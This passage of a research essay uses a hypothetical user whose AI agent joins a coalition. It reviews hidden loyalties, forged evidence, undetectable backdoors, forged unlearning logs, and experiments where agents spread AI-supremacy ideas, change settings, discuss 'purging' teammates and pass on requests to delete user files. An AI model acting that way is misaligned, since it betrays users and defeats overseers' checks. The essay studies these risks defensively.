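|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from a genuine remark | 1.50 | 2.50 | W |
| Has the planted bonus, learned nothing | 1.00 | 0.00 | Y |
| Learned from a genuine remark and has the bonus | 3.50 | 2.50 | Y |
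| Learned from a forged remark | 1.50 | 2.50 | W |

The choice between W and Y works as a conflict test. The honest learner picks W because it offers the same privacy for a pound less. Both agents with the bonus stay with Y, even the one that is right about Mara's wish for privacy.

The test can miss a small bonus. When the prices differ by £1, an agent with a 50p bonus still picks W. Setting W's price at £65.90 would reveal any bonus above 10p.

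An agent could also have an innocent reason for choosing Y, such as believing that Y answers the phone faster, so a better test is to keep the suppliers the same and change only which one the coalition supports. Mara's agent should ignore that change if it doesn't affect her price or service. If the agent switches from Y to W when the coalition does, that is much stronger evidence of disloyalty than a single choice of Y.

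Tests of real models for hidden loyalties rely on similar comparisons, but a model may detect the test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if an agent can detect signs of testing, good behavior in a finite set of tests is compatible with more than one underlying aim.

### Forged evidence

Suppose Mara never asked about her address and another household's agent forged the remark. Her agent gives the forged remark the same weight as a genuine one, so it reaches the same probability of 0.75. Its only goal is still to serve her, so it picks W over Y and will make the same choice as the honest learner in any test. If W did not exist, the forgery would have won the coalition a customer and cost Mara £6 a month with no benefit to her.

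Only checking the source can expose this. One source is Mara, who may remember whether she made the remark, but she can't be expected to remember everything she has said to an agent over several months.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that a signed statement can be the same, byte for byte, whether it is true or false. A digital signature can therefore prove that another household's agent vouched for the report of Mara's remark and that nobody has altered the report since, but not that Mara made the remark.

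They also propose tracing each record back through the records it came from, because a claim copied through five summaries may still have only one source. In Mara's case, suppose a weaker remark is only 1.25 times as likely if she cares about privacy as if she doesn't. If her agent counts the remark once, the probability that she cares rises to 0.56 and the agent stays with X. If three households' agents pass on the same remark and her agent counts it three times, the probability rises to 0.66 and it switches to Y. The agent's belief is then wrong even though nobody has lied. Tracing works only if every record lists all the records it came from, which Alpay and Alpay have to assume.

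An agent can also allow for doubt about a source. Suppose a remark like the one about her address would ordinarily turn up 60% of the time if Mara cares and 20% of the time if she doesn't. The agent thinks there is an even chance that someone in the coalition would have supplied the remark whether or not she cares. The probability of seeing the remark is then 80% if she cares and 60% if she doesn't, so it is only 1.33 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. The probability that she cares rises to 0.57, which makes her privacy worth £5.70, and the agent stays with X.

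Alpay and Alpay's design would also protect the agent's aim by keeping the owner's instructions in a separate channel and accepting changes only with her signature. No sentence in the stored records could then become an instruction by itself. They prove that an attacker must break the underlying cryptography to alter a signed record or forge a change of instructions, provided the system labeled its records correctly and works as designed. This would stop a line such as "prefer the coalition's suppliers" from gaining authority over Mara's agent, but not a forged remark that someone had already labeled as hers. The proof also does not cover a disposition that training has put into the model's weights.

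### When the estimate drifts

Another check is that an agent that reasons correctly cannot expect in advance that the evidence will push its estimate in a particular direction. The probability that Mara cares rises to 0.75 if the remark about her address turns up and falls to 0.33 if it doesn't. The agent expects to see the remark 40% of the time, so its average estimate afterwards is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.5, the same as before.

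*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) builds on this property. It calls a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the result it should expect, and uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says, and would find it easier to succeed as a banker. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns a fact by asking either one. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child learns nothing from the answer and is in effect choosing the career by choosing whom to ask.

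Armstrong and colleagues worry about an agent that steers its own learning toward goals that are easy to achieve. Members of a coalition could instead steer the agent's learning by choosing which evidence it sees. If a hundred agents came back from the coalition and nearly all had become more confident that their principals cared about privacy, this would be suspicious, but it could also be honest learning from starting estimates that were too low.

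A stable average does not prove honest learning either. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, but it is now always rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Similarly, a coalition that swapped two households' records could leave the average estimate unchanged while making both agents wrong about their principals.

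### Goals and reasoning from behavior alone

Mara has a version of her agent's problem, since she has to infer what it wants from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot determine what an agent wants. They call what a person would do in every situation a policy π. It comes from a reward function R, which contains the person's goals, and a planner p, which contains their reasoning with all its mistakes and biases, so that p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

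They were writing about people, but the theorem applies to any policy, including that of Mara's agent. The agent with the £2 bonus picks Y over W. Another agent might have no bonus and want only to serve Mara, but misread every price from the coalition's supplier as £2 lower than it is. It would see Y at £64 and value Y at £1 and W at nothing, just as the first agent does. If the coalition started supporting W instead, both agents would pick W.

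A conflict test can therefore show that an agent favors the coalition without showing whether the fault lies in its goals or its reasoning. Mara could point out the correct price. If the agent then switched to W, a misreading would be the more likely explanation. If it stayed with Y, it might be disloyal or making the same mistake again. Mara would then have good reason to stop using it but would not know what to repair.

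Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, can't determine which planner and reward function produced an agent's behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together. Some absurd explanations are very short by this measure, such as one in which the agent has no goals and its planner simply carries out its policy. Any explanation also has a reversed version of about the same length. For example, an agent that wants to help Mara and reasons well behaves just like one that wants to harm her and always picks the worst way of doing it.

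The argument about simplicity is less secure than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is more complex. One could object that the agent's real goals and reasoning may be the simplest way to produce its behavior, since they are what produced it. One could also object that the same reasoning would apply to physics, where a "law" that merely lists every event would fit the evidence too, yet a preference for simplicity seems to serve physicists well. Neither objection rules out the reversed explanation. It may be slightly longer than the original, but a difference that small can depend on the programming language in which the explanations are written.

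### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behavior or which goals are likely. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions.

A common model is noisy rationality, in which the probability that somebody chooses an option is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the option's value to that person and σ is the amount of noise. If σ is £1, an honest learner that values W at £1 more than Y would choose W over Y about 73% of the time, and the agent with only the £2 bonus would do so about 27% of the time. The tester could infer the size of the bonus from these frequencies, but only by also assuming that the agent reads prices correctly, because the agent that misreads prices would also pick W 27% of the time.

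Even under this assumption, behavior determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the state, and only if the observer already knows how the world responds to actions and how much the person discounts the future (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a weaker assumption: the observer knows only that the agent's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero as it learns. The observer can then discover which action the agent prefers in each state, but nothing general about how it ranks the others. In Mara's case, knowing the preferred action would not distinguish the honest learner from the same agent with a 50p bonus, because both prefer W.

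Assuming that people are noisily rational can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16–24%. But people also make systematic mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions attempts to add known biases to the models by hand or to learn them from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which wrong assumptions the common models can tolerate, and concludes that nobody will ever eliminate the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

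*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that observing the agent in more situations also helps narrow down its goals. This works only if the observer assumes something about how the agent reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer makes no such assumption, and so cannot infer the agent's goals even when it knows what the agent would do in every situation. Adding supplier W was informative because Mara assumed that her agent could compare two prices.

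*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies this kind of inference to language models. Its method keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain a model's outputs and narrows it as evidence accumulates. Mara could infer her agent's values in the same way, much as the agent infers hers.

Mara may care less about her agent's goals than about what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well past behavior predicts an AI's choices in new situations. They assume that the AI chooses what it thinks best and correctly understands the effects of its decisions in familiar situations. In one example, a medical AI starts treating patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Everything observed before fits two different sets of beliefs, which would lead the AI to choose opposite treatments.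 In other cases, an observer can at least rule out some decisions, and this is easier when the new conditions were already common in the old data. Testing the agent on electricity contracts may therefore give Mara little basis for predicting how it would handle her bank account.

Looking inside the agent can also narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob and calls, matching his bet. Her call fits both a desire to win his money and a desire to flatter him by losing, but the procedure she followed would distinguish them. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high. If she wants to flatter him, she estimates that chance from how confident he seems and calls if it is low.

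Reading the procedure works only if its parts mean what their names suggest, and a variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else. A language model's weights have no names, so an investigator would first have to find out which of them represent a supplier's price and which, if any, represent the coalition's interests.

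## Formal results on equivalence to a saved or unexposed copy

Mara can compare her returning agent with its snapshot without knowing the goals of either, but first she has to decide what would make the two equivalent.

### Four meanings of equivalence

Equivalence could mean that the two agents have the same weights, memory and instructions. Mara can check this in seconds by comparing files. But anything the agent learned and kept changes one of those files, so this definition rules out all learning. Comparing only the weights would be too lenient, because it would miss anything the coalition wrote into the agent's memory.

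Equivalence could mean that the returning agent and the copy give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. If they agree on 3,000 everyday decisions drawn at random, Mara can be 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than one in a thousand. But a backdoor triggered by a code in one tariff sheet in 100,000 would have only a 3% chance of appearing in her sample. This definition can therefore accept an agent with a rare planted behavior, yet it rejects an agent that has correctly learned that Mara values privacy.

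Requiring the agent to give the same outputs as the saved or unexposed copy on every input would rule out a backdoor, but it would also rule out any lesson that changes even one choice. Nobody could fully test whether an agent meets this requirement, because its input can be almost any text.

Finally, they could have the same goals. This test allows the agent to learn about Mara as long as it still aims to serve her. But an agent with a planted belief would pass because its goals are unchanged, and an agent with a backdoor might pass too, because a fixed response to a code is hardly a goal. Mara also can't observe goals directly, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that she can't deduce them from behavior without further assumptions.

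Two models with nearly identical weights can behave very differently. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image-recognition models, which changed the weights by at most 2% of their overall size. The altered models disagreed with the originals on 24% to 99% of test images. Conversely, a large network's weights can often change a lot without affecting its outputs.

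Restoring the snapshot trivially satisfies all four meanings, but Mara would also lose the honest lessons. She would prefer the agent that would have come back if nothing improper had reached it.

### Unlearning and the retrained model

The closest formal work is on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Much of the interest comes from privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on the weights of models already trained on it. The ideal result is the model that training from scratch without the record would have produced, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for procedures that need less and give nearly the same result.

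Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, give the standard definition of "nearly the same". D is the full training data, D_f is the forget set, which somebody wants removed, and D_r is the retain set, which is everything else. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model. U is the unlearning procedure, and Ā is a reference procedure that trains on the retain set alone. U is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

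P[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[Ā(D_r) ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, and each procedure can produce many different models. ε limits the ratio between the two procedures' probabilities of producing a given kind of model, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the two procedures have the same probability of producing any given kind of model. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, and retraining produces a kind of model 10% of the time, unlearning produces it at most about 11% of the time. An ε of 50 gives no useful guarantee, because it would allow the probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10²¹.

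Mara could take S to be all the models that favor the coalition. Suppose retraining without the coalition's material would produce such a model once in a thousand runs. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.0001, unlearning would produce one at most about 1.2 times in a thousand. Unlike anything she could learn from a sample of ordinary decisions, the guarantee covers every set S, including models with a backdoor nobody has thought to test for.

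Few methods achieve this guarantee. Most of the proofs require a convex loss function (roughly, an error surface with a single valley), and the loss functions of deep networks aren't convex. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built an audit to test claimed guarantees. It sets aside some batches of data, trains a model on a random half of them along with the retain set, and applies the unlearning procedure to that half. An auditor then tries to guess from the resulting model which batches were used in training. If the auditor guesses much better than chance, ε must be at least a certain size.

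In tests on images and Shakespeare's text, the lower bounds on ε were very small for two methods with proven guarantees, but often exceeded 50 for methods that need less computation and have no proofs. Such an audit can show that a claimed ε is too low but can't confirm it, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. It also requires repeating the training many times, and Mara can't keep sending her agent back to the coalition with a random half of the messages removed.

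When a method uses only the forget set, its result can also depend on the order in which the model was originally trained. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained language models on the same four datasets in different orders, then made each model unlearn the same dataset. The models diverged within a few steps, and the loss of accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 20% between orders. Models that behave differently can't all match a single retrained model. For a simple linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap eventually grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps.

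They also found that models usually forgot unwanted material most slowly when they had learned it last. An agent that has just left a coalition would be in this position if the stay had changed its weights. However, Mara can go back to the snapshot and retrain from there instead of subtracting the coalition's influence from the finished agent.

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes an established unlearning method that does something similar. It divides the data into parts, trains a separate submodel on each and saves copies during training. To remove an example, it returns to the last copy made before that example arrived and repeats the training from there without it. This is about 2.5 to 4.6 times as fast as starting again. Mara could save similar effort by keeping a snapshot for every week of the stay.

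### What the final weights can prove

Suppose the company that runs Mara's agent offers to retrain it without the coalition's messages and gives her the new weights as proof. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that weights can't prove the messages were left out, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

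Training usually proceeds in small steps. At step t, the algorithm takes a batch of b examples and changes the weights w as follows:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇L(w_t, x_i)

L(w_t, x_i) is the model's error on example x_i. Its gradient ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The update depends only on the average gradient, so two examples that would move a weight by 1 and 5 have the same effect as two that would move it by 2 and 4.

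Thudi and colleagues describe how a dishonest trainer can hide the use of an example. The training log lists the weights after every step and the batch that led to them. The trainer replaces the example's batch in the log with another that would have caused almost the same step, and leaves the logged weights unchanged. An inspector who recomputes the step gets a result within the permitted tolerance and accepts the log.

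They prove that this kind of forging is possible very generally if the trainer can choose the batch size and collect unlimited new examples. Almost every dataset is then part of a larger one whose training log the trainer can reproduce, to within any tolerance above zero, from entirely different examples. In an experiment with a small network that reads handwritten digits, they matched individual steps to within about 10⁻⁶ using large batches. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they could choose from only 1,000 examples. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the training process, so a claim to have unlearned data needs an outside audit. Their result is a mathematical analogue of Mele's case of Ann and Beth, who have the same values but different pasts.

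Forging is harder than the theorem might suggest. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) study the set of examples whose gradient is within a tolerance ε of the one the trainer wants to replace. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the definition of unlearning.) Under mild assumptions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of an example and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the example hardly affects its gradient. If d − r is 20, reducing ε tenfold shrinks the bound by a factor of ten billion.

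A forger would therefore need very unusual examples, which statistical tests might detect. Dixit and colleagues also cite earlier findings that rounding errors make exact forging unrealistic and that forged steps typically produce larger errors than honest recomputation. An inspector with a strict tolerance could probably catch many forgeries, but would need the log to do so because the weights alone prove nothing.

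None of this helps with an agent that stores its lessons as text. Somebody in the coalition can forge a memory entry's history just by changing its source from "another household's agent" to "Mara". The forger doesn't have to match any gradients, and the false entry looks ordinary.

Weng and colleagues address forging by recording the process as it happens. A protected part of the processor tracks which data went into which submodel and certifies that the training ran as claimed. The scheme also checks that the company answers requests with the retrained model, because the company could otherwise retrain one copy for show and keep using the old one. A similar record for Mara's agent would list every message it received and every memory entry it wrote, in a place that neither the agent nor the coalition could alter. Like a digital signature, this record would show where an entry came from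 but not whether it was true.

Forging matters less to Mara than to someone who objects to any use of their data, because she mainly cares how well the agent will serve her. The risk to her is that somebody attaches a clean-looking log to a disloyal agent.

### Whether a retrained copy is the right target

Alkhatib and colleagues think unlearning research should stop treating the retrained model as its target, because closeness in weights does not ensure closeness in behavior, a trainer can forge the proof, and the retrained model may still do what people wanted to prevent. To illustrate the last reason, they show an image generator drawing SpongeBob although its developers had trained it only on openly licensed pictures. They also cite a language model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels but could still infer a lot about them from sources such as Wikipedia.

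The objection about weights applies to methods that only move one set of weights close to another. It has less force against the (ε, δ) definition, which compares how often two procedures produce each kind of model, including models that pick the coalition's supplier. If ε and δ are small, the two procedures must produce such models at similar rates.

The objection to the retrained model itself is more serious for Mara. If her snapshot already favored the company's commercial partners, an agent retrained from it will probably favor them too.

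Alkhatib and colleagues propose judging a model by its outputs, after someone defines which outputs are acceptable. The model must give acceptable outputs in at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases it should still handle, and fail to give them in at least a fraction β of the cases it should have forgotten. A company could also certify, for example, that its system reveals a user's private information at most 1% of the time.

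They answer three objections to this. The first is that privacy law restricts the use of personal data as well as what a model reveals. They reply that unlearning also has other purposes, and that separate research on the weights should address the legal requirement. The second is that somebody has to specify the harm in advance, whereas similarity to a retrained model seems to cover every harm. They think this generality is misleading, given the flaws they describe, and prefer an explicit criterion. The third is that the guarantee assumes later cases will resemble the test cases, which an adversary can prevent. They accept that this limitation is real but expect statistical methods for changing data to make it manageable.

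Their replies are less convincing for planted disloyalty. Mara could write a criterion for a known harm, such as leaking her address, but she doesn't know what the coalition may have planted. An average also gives her little protection if the coalition can choose when the agent is disloyal. If her agent favors the coalition in only 1% of decisions, those could be the ones worth most to the coalition.

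*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, by Xu and Strohmer (2025), takes another approach that needs no retrained model for comparison. Their marginal unlearning removes only what the unwanted data added beyond the retained data. They measure this with the mutual information I(S′; Z), where S′ is the output under audit and Z labels whether the data came from the retained data alone or from a mixture that includes the unwanted data. The mutual information is zero when the output reveals nothing about the label. If Mara's own remarks already show that she values privacy, a forged message saying the same adds little. Marginal unlearning would then leave the agent's belief largely intact, which is what she would want.

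All these methods start with data already divided into what to keep and what to remove. Someone who asks a company to delete her records knows which are hers, but Mara doesn't know which of the coalition's messages were improper, and that is most of what she wants to find out. She could remove everything from the coalition, which would take her back to the snapshot, or remove nothing and keep the returning agent as it is.

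### The replay test

The replay test tries to avoid this problem by checking the agent's information before judging the agent. Mara could carry it out as follows:

1. She starts a copy of the snapshot where neither the coalition nor the returning agent can reach it.
2. She lists everything the returning agent acquired during its stay, including messages, documents, memory entries and any training data.
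3. Someone other than the returning agent checks each item against a source outside the coalition, such as Mara's own chat history or a supplier's published terms.
4. She gives the copy the items that passed, in their original order.
5. She has both agents make the same decisions several times, because their outputs vary by chance. A second copy with the same items shows how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.
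6. She tries to trace any further disagreement to an item that the copy did not receive.

Suppose the suppliers are X, Y and W from the earlier example, except that W now costs £65.50. The snapshot picks X, the cheapest. An agent that accepts the remark about Mara's address picks W, which protects her data for less than Y does. If it also has the planted bonus for Y, it picks Y instead.

| What the agent brought back | Result of the check | Copy picks | Returning agent picks |
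|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine remark | Confirmed | W | W |
| Genuine remark and planted bonus | Remark confirmed | W | Y |
| Forged remark | Rejected | X | W |
| Forged remark | Wrongly confirmed | W | W |
| Genuine remark | Could not be confirmed | X | W |

The test exposes the bonus, because the two agents have the same information about Mara and still choose differently. But a forgery that the checker misses gives the same result as honest learning, and a genuine remark that nobody could confirm gives the same result as a forgery that the checker caught. The test is therefore only as reliable as the checking. The choice of supplier here depends on one remark, so a single checking mistake can make the result wrong.

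Checking avoids the circularity for some items, because anyone can look up a supplier's price or its policy on selling data without judging whether the agent is loyal. Checking works less well for claims about what Mara wants. Her chat history can show that she asked about her address but not how much she cares, and if the checker has to ask her, the snapshot standard depends on her judgment.

A checker who examines items one at a time can also miss a biased selection. The coalition might share every true report of a data leak at rival suppliers and none about its own. Each report would pass the check, and the copy would draw the same mistaken conclusion as the returning agent. Mara could reduce this risk by letting the copy search for more evidence itself.

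True information can also change an agent's aims. In an earlier example, the coalition honestly persuaded Mara's agent that the bills of poorer households mattered more than hers. If the copy receives the same facts and arguments, it may be persuaded too. Both agents would then act against her, and her agent would pass the replay test. To prevent this, she would have to withhold from the copy any arguments for serving anyone else, even those with true premises.

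Lessons trained into the weights are even harder to replay because they aren't separate items. Mara would have to train the copy on the checked data. Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the order of training could matter, so two agents might differ even if nobody had planted anything.

If the returning agent keeps all its lessons as text, Mara may no longer need it. She could use the copy instead, since it has the agent's old weights and the checked information. She would lose the genuine lessons that nobody could confirm, and any forgery that passed the check would remain. Comparing the two agents would still help her find out what the coalition had planted, and a disagreement might point to a lesson worth checking again.

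### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even with perfect checking, Mara can compare the agents on only a limited number of decisions. For some backdoors, more testing would not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company hides a backdoor in the model and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change a loan application so that the model approves it.

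Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a model can be backdoored so that no efficient test can find a single input on which it differs from the original, even if the tester can put any questions to both models. "Efficient" here means that the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of online security already does. The result implies that a tester can't establish in general that two models give the same outputs on all inputs.

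Another result shows that, for two simple kinds of model, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the tester has the full weights and training data and the company used exactly the data that the customer supplied. For one kind of model, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that a hidden group of mutually connected points is hard to find in a large random network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks, in which the difference is too small to detect reliably with any amount of computing power.

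The lattice assumption has recently been challenged. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI models, that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods when the keys are extremely large. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), describes lower long-term confidence in structured lattices but higher confidence in unstructured ones. Goldwasser and colleagues' result relies on lattice problems in general rather than the structured kind, so it still seems to hold.

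These proofs concern fairly simple models, not language-model agents, and they assume the attacker controls training. The company that built Mara's agent had that control, but a coalition that only sends the agent messages does not. The results therefore give more reason to worry about the snapshot's loyalty than about what happened during the stay.

Mara also has an advantage over a tester who can only ask questions, because she has both sets of weights. If nobody was supposed to change them, comparing the files will show whether anyone did. If the agent's legitimate learning also updated its weights, a difference between the files no longer shows tampering.

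Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what a coalition can hide if it influences the weights by supplying training data. Suppose the coalition plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, meaning the responses the model should learn to give. The training procedure must then be able to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule that identifies triggers. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

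The defender's examples must include inputs that trigger the backdoor, and full access to the model does not provide them. Mara would have to find some through her own tests or wait until the agent misbehaved.

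## Experiments on how AI agents change in groups

A coalition usually has only messages to work with, and several recent experiments examine what messages between agents can do. Some of the effects are useful. When Anthropic had agents look for security flaws in software, a coordinating group found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The group processed about four times as many tokens (pieces of text), and roughly half of the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Excluding those flaws, the group still found about five per million tokens, compared with about three for the separate agents.

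Mara may therefore want her agent to keep joining coalitions, but she needs to know what else it could pick up from them. Most of the experiments end when the agents stop interacting, so they provide more evidence about how an agent changes than about how long the change lasts.

### A cause nobody asked for

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. In one setting, six coding agents worked on a shared programming project. Five had ordinary instructions. They took tasks from a queue, edited shared files, sent each other private messages and kept memory files. The researchers gave the sixth agent an idea to promote and allowed it only to send messages. Each agent had 30 turns. The researchers then warned the five that their context was about to be wiped and let them save whatever was important to them.

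A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as having adopted the idea only if its file scored 3, meaning that it clearly argued for the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues also considered judging the conversations or questioning the agents afterwards, but found these measures noisier. The memory file is sensible to examine in a returning agent because the agent brings it back. But an agent that praises a cause in its notes might still put its user's interests first when the two conflict.

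Two of the ideas were benign (concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (that one country should dominate the world, and that AI should dominate humans). The harmful ideas generally spread less. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash took up the idea that AI should dominate humans, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Benign ideas could spread in all of these models, although DeepSeek failed to record the AI welfare idea in its memory, apparently because it was not capable enough. Adoption was low when the sixth agent could reach only one teammate and relied on it to pass the idea on.

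In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the sixth agent wrote to its teammates about whales and asked what the subject meant to them. Many soon adopted the cause. The sixth agent then proposed a project on underwater listening, and an agent that had started with ordinary instructions passed the proposal on to others. The team wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no access to email. By the end, some memory files contained detailed plans for the translation project, and one included a suggestion to turn the team's software into a tool for coordinating whale research.

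The agents may have learned some true facts about whales, but this was not value learning, because the messages contained no evidence that the project's owner wanted to help whales. The new aim was planted, however good the cause, because it came from another agent and took time away from the assigned work. The replay test could miss this, just as it could miss an agent's conversion to the cause of poorer households.

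Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected AI supremacy but adopted a love of whales, so its resistance seems to depend on whether an idea is harmful rather than on whether the user authorized it. This is a problem for Mara, because a preference for the coalition's electricity supplier would look about as harmless as a love of whales.

A harmful idea had worse effects when it did spread. In a team of Gemini 3 Flash agents, several stopped their tasks to work for AI supremacy and changed settings so that the message would reappear. Attempts to act outside the team's own files were rarer, occurring in one of 20 trials. The agents often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined, sometimes in conversations between two agents that had both started with ordinary instructions. A coalition could therefore pressure Mara's agent through members that nobody had set up to do so.

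### After the context is wiped

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether an idea could survive without continuous contact. They paired an agent that carried an idea with a fresh agent, each on its own computer, and gave both ten turns. They then wiped the context. If the fresh agent had taken up the idea, it then met another fresh agent, with only its files to remind it of what had happened. Some chains continued for ten meetings.

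One of those files held the agent's persona and standing instructions, which the system inserted into the prompt at the start of every session. The agent could edit this file, as agents can in OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents.

Many ideas survived the wipe, but their content often changed. A message about American dominance turned into one about the computer systems the agents ran on. An argument for AI rights became a practice of treating the next agent as a real mind. Agents kept passing on the altered versions just as readily. A returning agent could therefore have a planted idea that no member of the coalition intended, and Mara might miss it if she looked only for signs of the members' known goals.

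The researchers also tried to get agents to carry out a specific request and pass it on. The four requests were to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly tag the user's code, delete the user's files, and install software from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, although no harmful ideology had spread on Haiku. The request to delete files came with a false claim that a previous user had left them behind. An agent that complied had a planted belief, but may still have wanted to serve its own user. An agent that advertised the coin because it liked the idea of a tradition shared between agents had taken on a new aim.

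Agents passed a request on more often when they stored it in their standing instructions. About 88% of the agents that took up a request stored it there, and they passed it on in 55% of their later meetings. The other 12% stored it in another file and passed it on in only 17% of theirs, because it no longer appeared in their prompt. Mara should therefore check her agent's standing instructions first, and could prevent some of these changes by not letting the agent edit them. A request in an ordinary memory file may do nothing for a long time, but it could still affect the agent if the agent later reads that file.

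Models differed a lot in how easily they took up these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused completely, deleting the request from its own instructions and warning the other agent. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, but here it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so capability alone does not predict resistance. Agents with their own tasks spread the requests less, mostly because they got distracted. Agents were more suspicious when the prompt described the contact as being on a social network.

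The most effective protection was a short paragraph in the fresh agent's standing instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. This stopped almost all transmission, even after the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome it. A warned agent often persuaded the other one to clean up its instructions. These results come from the pairs rather than the six-agent team, where an agent hears from several others at once.

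The warning may help less against the threats that matter most to Mara. A forged remark about her wish for privacy contains no request to pass it on, so it would not resemble the ideas in the warning. A broader warning against trusting other agents might make her agent reject the forgery, but it could also make her agent reject a true report about a supplier.

Papadopoulos and colleagues think the present risk is limited. They built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not get an idea to spread there through posts alone. They also found several attempts to spread ideas on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful. A coalition differs from a social network, though, because its members have a reason to trust each other and to read what the others send.

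### Drift in competitive games

An agent can also change when nobody is trying to change it. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had language models play games in which cooperation benefits everyone but each player is tempted to cheat. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets five and the other gets nothing. Three players talked and then chose whether to cooperate, over five rounds.

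Chang and colleagues followed a player with neutral instructions over more than 3,500 games. It played either with two others like itself, or with one player told to value cooperation and another told to win by any means, including lying. Before and after each game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, such as agreeableness and psychopathy. A model's score for each trait was the share of its answers that matched the trait.

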